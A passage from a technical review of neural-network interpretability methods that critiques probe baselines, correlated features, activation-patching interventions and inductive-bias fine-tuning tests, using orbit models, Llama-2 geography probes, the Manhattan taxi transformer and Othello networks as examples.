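The same is true of orbits, where the planet's current position already determines the force. A linear probe therefore tests only how accessible the force is. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and recommend that researchers define it properly and study it directly.

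A later paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), gives one definition, which measures how much someone with limited data could learn from a representation. The paper proves that processing can increase information measured this way. The inequality above holds only for an ideal observer who already knows the true distribution.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. For parts of speech, probes extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9 per cent. In the other six, they extracted slightly less from BERT. That would be impossible with perfect probes, and the researchers attribute it to limited training data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's gain was at most 12 per cent.

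A raw-input baseline fits the same probe to the network's input, to measure how much the network adds. A rough baseline for force can be calculated from Liu and colleagues' settings, although it is not in their paper. For circular orbits with sizes spread evenly from 0.5 to 2 units, all running in the same direction, a linear probe given only the planet's current coordinates has an R² of about 0.28 for the force components. Adding the previous position raises this to about 0.94, without any network.

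The second position helps because the planet moves more slowly on larger orbits, where the force is also weaker. The step from one position to the next, turned through a right angle, points roughly at the sun and shrinks as the orbit grows. A weighted sum can make this turn by using the y coordinates to predict the x component of the force. Elongated orbits should lower the score considerably because the force changes steeply near the sun, and a weighted sum still cannot predict the force's magnitude. On rounder orbits, though, a weighted sum of the two positions can score above 0.9 on a force component without a transformer.

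Another baseline is a network with the same structure but random weights. Probes on such networks often do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe on this network got 96.3 per cent of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent for the first and second trained layers. The second trained layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network's, but its selectivity was 31.4 compared with 20.6, so the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity. The untrained network fell further behind when the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, scoring 79.9 per cent compared with 89.7 per cent for the first trained layer.

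Random layers do well because a weighted sum of enough curved functions of the input, even random ones, can approximate many quantities. That could also explain the force magnitude score of Liu and colleagues' two-position network. If a force probe also scored 0.999 on an untrained copy, the score would be no evidence of what the network learned from orbits. If it scored 0.7 on the untrained copy, training would have removed most of the remaining error. Vakalis builds this kind of test into the definition of success by requiring a preset margin over comparison networks.

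### Correlated quantities

A probe for one quantity may score well because the network encodes another that is correlated with it. On the circular orbits just described, 1/r and 1/r² each predict the other with an R² of about 0.97. A probe for force magnitude would therefore score about 0.97 on a network that encoded only 1/r, which gives the planet's gravitational potential energy. Liu and colleagues' score of 0.999 is higher, but many published probe scores are not. Because the sun in Liu and colleagues' data always has the same mass, the force magnitude equals 1/r² in every example, and no probe on those data can distinguish force from a pure function of distance. Simulations with suns of different masses could separate the two.

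A probe can use correlated quantities even when the right one is fully available. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a common type of classifier, which places its dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the concept of interest has the value +1 or −1 in the nearest examples of the two classes, and an unrelated feature is +0.5 or −0.5 in the same examples. A line based on the concept alone separates the classes perfectly, with a gap of 1 on each side. Tilting it to use both features widens the gap to √(1 + 0.25), about 1.12, so the classifier gives the unrelated feature half as much weight as the concept.

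Least-squares probes avoid this flaw if the activations encode the quantity exactly, because any weight on another feature would then add error. In practice, the encoding is noisy, and most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which favors spreading the weight over correlated features.

Correlation can also make a property decodable when the network's task does not require it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject, never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these networks about as well as from networks whose task required it. The result held even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so earlier training on other text does not explain it.

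Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlation by running the regression backwards. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of known features. They then drop one feature, refit, and measure how much more of the activations' variance goes unexplained:

contribution of a feature = (1 − R² without it) − (1 − R² with all features)

If the other features can stand in for the missing one, the contribution is near zero.

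Shen and colleagues tested this on wav2vec2, a speech model. In the encoding probe, dropping the speech sounds left more variance unexplained than dropping the speaker, even though an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3 per cent. After they further trained the model to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variance there.

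For orbits, the method would predict activations from positions, velocities, ellipse parameters and force together, and then again without force. A lower R² without force would mean that the activations contain something force-like that a weighted sum of the other features can't supply. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which features the experimenter lists and how many numbers each one takes up. The change in R² also doesn't measure how important force is to the network, which could depend on a quantity that accounts for very little of the variance in its activations.

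### Maps and timelines in language models

Some of the best-known probe results come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They then fitted linear probes to the activations at each name's last token to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a figure's year of death. On held-out names, the R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for years. They called their findings "the basic ingredients of a world model" and took them as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics.

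Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes on the same names without a language model. The simplest replacement was GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Each name was represented by the average of its words' lists. Another replacement, Wikipedia2Vec, has one list per Wikipedia article, so places that share a name get separate lists. The table covers only the names that have a Wikipedia article.

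| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one list per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

When Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers per name, the same as GloVe, the scores fell by only 0.01 or 0.02, so having more numbers does not explain Llama-2's advantage. The comparison with Wikipedia2Vec somewhat favours Wikipedia2Vec, because it is given the correct identity of each place or person, while Llama-2 has to infer it from the name.

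A further control predicts that every place is at the average position of its country. This gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores, so most of what the probe recovers could be the country. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though still higher than GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05. Word associations can indicate a place's country. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to the names of American universities.

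Karkada and colleagues derive mathematically why word associations should produce maps at all. Methods like GloVe start from a table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

They assume that for words on a line or a map, such as years or cities, this number depends only on how far apart the two words are. A table with that symmetry breaks down into waves, so each number in a word's list is a sine or cosine of the word's position, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. Months form a circle because they repeat every year.

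A linear probe can rebuild the position by adding waves together. In the simplest version of the theory, where positions x run from −1 to 1 and the ends join up,

x ≈ (2/π) × [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

R² is 0.61 with one wave, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten, so a few slow waves are enough for a good map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

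The effect doesn't depend on the words of interest appearing together. The circle of months remained even after all co-occurrences between months were deleted from the table. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" goes with December, "beach" with August), and these are enough to put the months in order.

These results undermine the inference that a model has gone beyond word statistics because a probe can read coordinates from it, but they leave open whether language models have maps. How often words co-occur reflects the real distances between places, so a method that compresses these statistics well will recover some geography. Barenholtz treats the statistics as an alternative to a world model, while Karkada and colleagues treat them as its source and describe the result as a form of perceptual grounding. Gurnee and Tegmark's distinction between superficial statistics and a representation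 of the real world may therefore be less sharp than those terms suggest. Neither Barenholtz nor Karkada and colleagues test whether a language model uses the coordinates to answer questions about geography, which would require interventions.

Barenholtz proposes harder tests, including fitting the probe on four continents and testing it on the fifth. All the probes failed this test, including the one on Llama-2, with R² values of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The wave theory suggests that these failures don't necessarily rule out an internal map. A sum of waves fitted to one stretch of a line need not continue correctly beyond it, so a linear probe could fail on a new continent even if the model's geometry were accurate everywhere. A probe that started with the right waves would make the test fairer.

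Word associations can also affect results despite controls designed to exclude them. In one study of emotion in a language model, the stories used to find each emotion were written under a ban on naming it. Such a ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves words associated with it, such as those describing arrests and lost jobs. Barenholtz took similar stories, covering twelve emotions, and averaged the fixed vectors of their words. These averages identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of new stories, against 8 per cent for guessing.

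### When a linear probe fails, and the price of a stronger one

A probe can score poorly on a property that is fully encoded, so it is risky to read a low score as a sign that the property is absent, as some researchers have. Suppose an activation holds a month's position on the circle of months exactly, as a cosine and a sine, and an experimenter probes for the month's number from 1 to 12. The best weighted sum has an R² of only 0.63. It puts January at 5.5 and December at 7.5, close together because they are neighbours on the circle. Probes for the cosine and the sine would each score 1, so the poor score comes from the choice of target.

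Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The simpler probe, linear in each of the two words' activations, was right 89.0 per cent of the time, and a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9 per cent. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to the simpler probe.

A stronger probe can find such encodings, but its success is weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely success is when the network has computed the quantity than when it hasn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a linear probe succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. A success then multiplies the odds that the network computed the quantity by nine. For a large nonlinear probe, the figures might be 99 and 90 per cent, because it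 can often do the computation itself, so a success multiplies the odds by only 1.1. In this example, a failure divides the odds by nine for the linear probe and by ten for the nonlinear one, and a strong probe's failure also rules out many more forms of encoding.

Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is right for their purpose of measuring how much information the activations contain, since a weak probe underestimates it. But for orbits that amount is known in advance, so a nonlinear probe's perfect score would be no evidence of what the transformer had computed.

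Another option is to keep the probe linear and change the target, as with the cosine and sine of the month. Linear probes for black and white pieces did poorly on a network trained on Othello games, but researchers were able to decode the board state with linear probes after changing the target.

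## Interventions: whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe passes every control, the network may not use the quantity it finds. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which is an edit to the activations during a forward pass. The result can still mislead, because an edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the quantity, or leave it unchanged even though the network relies on the quantity.

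### Swapping one value into a forward pass

Liao and Cao's procedure, which is typical, starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose multipliers form a list w with one entry for each entry in the activation h. Dividing w by its length gives a direction û of length 1. The component of h along û is û·h, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of û and h and adding the results.

The experimenter then picks two inputs, a target s and a donor s′, and runs the network on both as far as the probed layer. The target's activation keeps everything except its component along û, which takes the donor's value:

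edited h = h(s) + û × (û·h(s′) − û·h(s))

Suppose activations have only two numbers and û = (0.6, 0.8). A target activation of (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along û, and a donor activation of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6. The edit adds 0.4 × û to the target activation, giving (1.24, 2.32). This changes the target's component along û to the donor's and leaves the rest of the target's activation unchanged.

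The remaining layers turn the edited activation into a prediction, which the experimenter compares with the unedited one. Liao and Cao reduce each prediction to a single number g and repeat the swap for many pairs. Their main score is the transfer correlation:

τ = correlation between (change in g) and (donor's value − target's value)

A τ near 1 means the output follows the swapped-in value, and a τ near 0 means it does not. They also report the slope, the change in g per unit change in the quantity.

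Almost any edit disturbs a network a little, so Liao and Cao repeat the swap along a random direction and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled values. They count the original result only if τ is near 0 for both.

### Energy in models of pendulums, planets and waves

Liao and Cao trained small networks to predict the next state of several physical systems from the current one. They compared how a swap affected the network's next-state prediction with how it affected the output of a head, a small extra network that they trained on the frozen activations to produce the conserved quantity or an equivalent of it. They also tested Poseidon-B, a published network with 158 million weights, on trajectories of fluid flow.

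| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Wave equation | energy | 0.99 (see below) | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, middle layer | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

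For the pendulum, the slope on the next-state prediction was zero to four decimal places, about a third of the slope for a random direction. The result was the same for networks that read a stretch of past states, including a transformer. Liao and Cao conclude that these networks represent energy without using it. This makes physical sense because a pendulum's angle and velocity already determine its next state, so a network that has both doesn't need energy to predict it.

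The rows for the wave equation and Kepler energy are weaker evidence than they appear. The R² of 0.99 for the wave equation comes from a network trained to output energy. In the network trained to predict the next state, the probe reached only 0.13, so that network had little decodable information about energy to leave unused. Liao and Cao attribute the low R² for Kepler energy to chaotic motion, but two bodies under an inverse-square force follow regular ellipses. Their "central force" system also obeys the same equation of motion as the Kepler system, yet swapping angular momentum gives a τ of 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other. Evidently, τ depends on details of the network or the sampling as well as on the physics.

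A more serious problem with the zeros is that τ tracks a signed change in one output coordinate, and signed changes can cancel. Suppose two pendulums are at the lowest point of their swing, one moving at +2 and the other at −2, and both are given the energy of a donor that passes that point at speed 3. In a network that relied entirely on energy, the first predicted velocity would rise by 1 and the second would fall by 1. Although energy rose by 2.5 in both cases, τ and the slope would both be zero over many such pairs, as if the predictions had not changed. The same problem arises with planets whose orbits point in all directions.

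Liao and Cao describe the coordinate they track only as the one sensitive to the invariant (their word for a conserved quantity). If it is a signed position or velocity, their test can't distinguish predictions that didn't change from predictions that changed in opposite directions. Reporting the average size of the change, alongside the average for random directions, would distinguish them. Until someone does that, the argument from physics supports the conclusion about energy better than τ does.

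They also tested whether the results of the swap predict performance on unfamiliar data. On a separate task, twelve networks could use either the right quantity or a shortcut that worked only in training. A probe decoded the right quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Outside the training range, six networks failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six scored 1.00. The gap between the two values of τ (trained head minus the network's own output) averaged −0.13 in the networks that failed and 0.66 in the others, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97.

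So a network can have a perfect probe score and still fail completely out of distribution. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks fall into two tight groups, and anything that differs between the groups will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that the gap predicts how badly an orbit model does on an orbit of unfamiliar size.

### Quantities tied to the output

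The total momentum of two equal masses on a spring is output-entangled in Liao and Cao's sense, because it is the sum of the velocities that the network outputs. An edit to it in a late layer can therefore move the prediction even if the network never computed momentum as such. Liao and Cao set these cases aside as confounded. (They give the spring's τ as −0.69 in one place and −1.02 in others. No correlation can be below −1, so the second figure must be something else.)

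Under the second half of their rule, a quantity with no linear relation to the outputs will look inert. This may be due to their score as much as to the networks. Because of the cancellation problem, a quantity with no linear relation to the tracked coordinate will tend to get a τ near zero even in a network that depends on it.

To test the rule, they kept the spring's momentum P and trained a head to output asinh(P), a curve that rises more slowly as P increases. τ changed to 0.60, and they attribute this to the algebra of the output alone. But a head trained to output a function of momentum has to depend on momentum, so the experiment changes the task as well as the algebra.

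Poseidon-B is a clearer example, because the sum of one velocity component over the whole flow is linear in the output. Swapping this sum in the middle of the network had almost no effect (τ = 0.06), although a probe decoded it almost perfectly. In a layer close to the output, τ rose to 0.36, and the slope was about 800 times that for kinetic energy at the same layer. The algebraic effect therefore depends on how much nonlinear computation remains between the edit and the output.

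The orbit network of Liu and colleagues receives two positions 0.2 time units apart, so raising the x component of the force by 1 should move the next x by 0.2², or 0.04, on a wide, round orbit. If a late layer stores only copies of the previous, current and next positions, a probe can still compute the force from them using the earlier finite-difference formula, and an edit along the probe's direction will shift all three. When the layer stores the copies equally strongly along perpendicular directions, an edit that raises the probe's force reading by 1 moves the next x by 1/150, or about 0.007.

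τ would be close to 1 in both cases, because the output follows the edit either way. The slope would differ by a factor of six. Even that comparison isn't safe, since a layer that stored the three positions with unequal strength could give a slope anywhere between zero and the physically correct 0.04.

The magnitude of the force makes a better target, because it is not a weighted sum of positions. The edit should come at an early layer, before a probe can decode the next position. If the network uses the magnitude, raising it by 1 should move the planet's predicted position 0.04 closer to the sun. The experimenter would have to measure movement towards the sun rather than along x or y, because the direction along either axis depends on which side of the sun the planet is on.

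### Trained heads and redundant copies

The high values of τ in the last column of the table all depend on added heads. Liao and Cao fitted these heads until they reproduced the target quantity with an R² of at least 0.99, so they were bound to respond when that quantity changed. If a head used the same linear formula as the probe, the swap would change its output by exactly the difference between the probe's two readings, and τ would necessarily be close to 1.

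Liao and Cao reply that the difference must come from the objective, because the activations and the edit are identical in both tests. That is true, but the objective belongs to the head, and attaching a head that uses energy doesn't make the original network use it. The positive results show that the activations contain energy in a form that a later computation could use, which is only slightly more than the probe had already shown.

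The negative results face a different objection. A network may hold several copies of a quantity, so that replacing one leaves the others to do the work. Liao and Cao demonstrate this themselves with pendulum networks of different widths, using a head that certainly depends on energy:

| Numbers in the hidden layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
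| τ for the trained head | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

At width 64, a quantity that the head depends on by construction scores only 0.19. A stricter estimate in Liao and Cao's appendix lowers the pendulum's main figure for the head from 0.97 to 0.17. They accept that their positive values are lower bounds, but the same reasoning weakens any conclusion, based on a single direction, that a quantity is "not used".

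They therefore replaced 5 and then 16 directions at once, and the slopes for the next state were still no larger than for random directions. This would answer the objection if the slope reliably showed whether the network uses those directions, but it may not. A pendulum's state consists of only two numbers, so swapping 16 directions probably brings along much of the donor's angle and velocity, which should change the prediction a lot. The flat slope looks more like the result of changes cancelling out than of the edit having no effect.

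Methods such as INLP, amnesic probing and LEACE erase a quantity instead of replacing it. They remove linearly encoded information, so the network is less able to fall back on spare linear copies in the same layer, but they can remove too much. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which lists these methods among the precursors of its own edits, argues that an edit has to be selective, changing its target without corrupting the rest of the state. Force is hard to erase selectively because the planet's position determines it. If the position survives the edit, the next layer can compute the force again. Erasing the position as well would prevent this, but the network could then no longer predict the planet's motion.

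### Placebos in chess and pushes in Atari

Random directions are a weak control because most directions in a large activation have no effect on the later layers, so almost any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* uses a harder comparison. It studies a network with 270 million weights that plays chess without searching ahead. The quantity studied is whether a piece is pinned, meaning that it can't legally move because that would expose its king to attack.

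A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines, which used the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. Shifting the network's activations by the average difference between positions with and without a pin changed its estimate of who was winning. By the usual standards, these results would be enough to show that the network uses its representation of pins.

As a control, the researchers then tried a direction for the broader situation in which a king stands on the same line as an enemy rook, bishop or queen. At the same strength, this control direction had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two were nearly perpendicular. The pin edit often changed the evaluation but rarely changed the recommended move. The probe and the edit also worked best at different layers.

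The placebo is closely related to pins, since every pin requires such a line. Because its effect is larger, the change in evaluation can't be attributed to pins in particular, though the network may still use them. A similar test for an orbit model would compare an edit to force with equally strong edits to speed and distance.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two systems that simulate Atari games from video, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise from an image. In the game Breakout, linear probes decoded the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of about 0.58 from each. They decoded the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99, but so did linear probes on raw pixels.

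The interventions cover one layer of IRIS on Breakout. Zhang pushed activations along a probe's direction with increasing strength and used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities for the next tokens moved. The correlation between the strength of the push and the KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses all three.

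A direction with no meaning would probably give the same correlation that Zhang reports. For modest pushes in any direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the push, and the correlation between evenly spaced numbers starting at zero and their squares is √15/4, or about 0.97. This calculation is not in Zhang's paper, which reports no random direction for comparison.

The sizes of the changes are more informative. With the strongest edit, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle, roughly what it takes to shift a 50 per cent prediction to 63 per cent. For the ball it was 0.002, roughly a shift from 50 to 53 per cent. If the network used the quantity, the predicted ball would move to where the edit had put it, but Zhang did not check whether it did.

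*Compact but Moving* (2026) adds that an immediate change in output, as in Zhang's test, doesn't show that a network can keep forecasting the altered future. It builds on an experiment in a simulated world of two objects, where one edit to a network's internal state, confined to four directions, redirected the next 12 steps of the forecast. Liao and Cao stop after one step so that accumulated errors don't obscure the effect, but a one-step test can miss anything that matters only over a longer forecast.

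### The Manhattan taxi dispute

The fullest set of interventions concerns a transformer trained on taxi directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass moves between them. They trained separate networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks.

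All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly every top-ranked move was legal, and a linear probe found the current intersection 91 per cent of the time for the shortest-route network, 92 for the noisy-route network and 99 for the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network passes their compression test if the continuations it generates after one route also get reasonable probability after the other. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the other two 0.10 or less.

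They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets with impossible orientations, some crossing over others. To test whether a good map with occasional errors could produce such a drawing, they corrupted correct routes at random, at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. When they forced detours by replacing three moves in four with the legal move the network ranked lowest, only 51 per cent of its routes stayed valid. They concluded that its world model was incoherent.

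Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they computed a direction by averaging the activations recorded there and subtracting the overall average. These directions identified the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

In their main intervention, the researchers edited the network's representation of the taxi's location. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, with a different move required from each. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the activation, added the direction representing the second, and checked the network's next move. In 93 per cent of 200 scenes, the network chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the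 destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of scenes when they used random intersections. This is much stronger evidence than a change in an output score, because the map determines the correct response to the edit in advance, and the network's output usually matched it.

The same edit along the directions of a linear probe succeeded at most 59 per cent of the time, although the probe read the position almost as accurately as the averages did. Training sets a probe's multipliers to separate one intersection from the rest, which includes cancelling whatever overlaps with it. The best direction for reading a quantity can therefore differ from the direction the network stores it along. Liao and Cao edit along the probe's direction, which is another reason a quantity the network uses could appear unused in their experiments.

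Beckmann and colleagues also tested the streets by inserting an intersection's direction, feeding the network a move, and looking for the intersection whose direction grew most. That intersection was the correct neighbour for 77 per cent of streets. A separate pair of directions encodes the bearing of the destination. Removing that pair cut the success rate on the longest trips from 94 to 23 per cent, while more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal.

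The network goes wrong because it packs its directions for 4,516 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On familiar rides, the signal for the true intersection is strong enough to dominate. After 60 or more moves, with the destination still at least 20 moves away, that signal weakens, and overlapping intersections can make illegal moves look legal. This situation occurs in only 0.1 per cent of training positions, but in 5.4 per cent of positions on routes generated for the map-drawing test. Those positions account for 57 per cent of the rides that leave the map.

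If this explanation is right, strengthening the true position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, and all three of the tests that had counted against the network improved:

| Test | Unedited | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Generated routes that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success under forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

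The experimenters supplied the correct position from outside, so some improvement is unsurprising, but that position would not have helped a network that had no map to apply it to. The repair is only partial, and the compression score in particular remains far from 1. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures on this score to the continuations rather than the starting point, because both routes led to the correct intersection inside the network in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

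The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model by a network's outputs, which must allow every legal continuation and no illegal one. The random-walk network still fails by that definition. Beckmann and colleagues refute only the inference from incoherent routes to an incoherent map. The comparison with random corruption doesn't save that inference, because interference produces errors that cluster on long rides and involve moves from other intersections. Such errors could distort a reconstructed map more than the same number of scattered ones.

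The original verdict holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. The intersection edit worked reliably for only 15 to 17 per cent of intersections in these networks, compared with 94 per cent in the random-walk network. Linear probe scores for the same networks were 91, 92 and 99 per cent. The interventions therefore revealed a difference in kind between networks whose probe scores were only a few percentage points apart.

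### Correcting an invariant that drifts

Another kind of intervention tests whether a network's forecasts improve when the experimenter holds constant a quantity the network has learned. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained the world model of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, on video of a frictionless pendulum. Without using physical labels, Bao then searched for a formula C(z), computed from the frozen network's internal state z, that stays nearly constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. In three separately trained networks, C(z) correlated with true energy at 0.97 to 0.98.

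That correlation alone would prove little, since the same search on untrained networks produced correlations as high as 0.91. Networks trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy, were a better control. In those networks, the search's best candidates correlated with energy at less than 0.1.

When the trained network runs forward without new frames, C drifts away from its starting value C₀. At each step, Bao moved the state part of the way back:

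new z = z − α × (C(z) − C₀) × ∇C / |∇C|²

Here ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the highest strength tested, the error over 50 frames fell by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent in the three networks. Enforcing random formulas of the same type raised the error by a median of 54 per cent.

The gain is small, and Bao measured it on the same trajectories used to find C. It also may not be specific to energy in every network. In two of the three, none of 20 random formulas did better across the range of strengths. In the third, 3 of the 20 did, and the best cut the error by 22 per cent, for reasons Bao can't explain.

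Bao's result could hold even if the network does not use energy in the sense that Liao and Cao test. A physicist can improve a long orbit simulation by nudging its energy back to the starting value, although the simulator updates positions from forces and never uses the energy. Similarly, energy drift can account for part of a network's forecast error without the network using energy to compute the next frame.

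## Fine-tuning tests and their dispute with frozen probes

Probes and interventions examine a network without training it further. Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tuned their orbit transformer on small new tasks and looked at how it generalized. Although the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, they concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was meant to measure, and that a linear probe can find that physics in the frozen network.

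### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit more than one rule. If the force on a planet is 4 at distance 1 and 1 at distance 2, both the inverse-square law 4/r² and the line 7 − 3r fit. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over all possible rules. A learner does well only on problems that suit its preferences among rules, which are called its inductive bias.

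Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should prefer rules that depend only on the state. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike a linear probe, it changes the network's weights.

The simplest version has a limited number of states and outputs of 0 or 1. The experimenter gives every state a random label, fine-tunes a copy of the network on some labelled inputs, and records the copy's predictions for other inputs. The next round uses a fresh copy and new random labels. Vafa and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 100 examples each. Many extrapolations are compatible with the examples, so they scored agreement between predictions instead of accuracy:

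R-IB = share of pairs with the same prediction, among inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − share of pairs with the same prediction, among inputs in different states

R-IB measures whether the network respects state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and moves left (L) or right (R). The lists R and RLR both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. Four fine-tuned copies might predict:

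| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | R | RLR | RR | RRRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only mistake is the 0 for RRRL in the second row. Same-state pairs agree in 7 of 8 cases, so R-IB is 0.875. Different-state pairs agree in 10 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.375. A perfect network would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because random labels for two different states match half the time. The published scores use a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, both scores here would be 0.75.

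Neither score means much alone, because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, while one that flips a coin for every input has the reverse.

### Walks on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues first tried the test on walks along a line of two to five positions, which they call a lattice. They compared a transformer with four networks that process sequences one item at a time: an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. After ordinary training, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. Inductive bias scores were high for short lines and fell as the lines got longer. With five positions, the LSTM scored 0.78 for R-IB and 0.92 for D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

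For Othello, they trained the same five designs on 20 million games, and more than 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were then legal moves. The fine-tuning inputs were different orders of the same ten opening moves, so a network couldn't score well just by noticing that two lists contained the same moves. They also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board, such as which color has more pieces. Each cell in the table below gives the score without pretraining, then with it.

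| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy, color with more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. The transformer's results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Pretraining on Othello left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, yet raised its accuracy on a question about the board from 75 to 96 per cent. The transformer clearly learned something from the games that helped it reason about boards, and the inductive bias scores did not reflect this.

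The paper's evidence that the scores predict performance on new tasks has a related problem. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report the size of its correlation with performance on three board questions, but not the sign. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published tables gives the same sizes (about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, meaning that networks with better ratios tended to do worse. The untrained RNN has a large influence because its nearly random predictions give it a ratio of about 23, but the correlations stay negative without it, at roughly −0.4 to −0.6.

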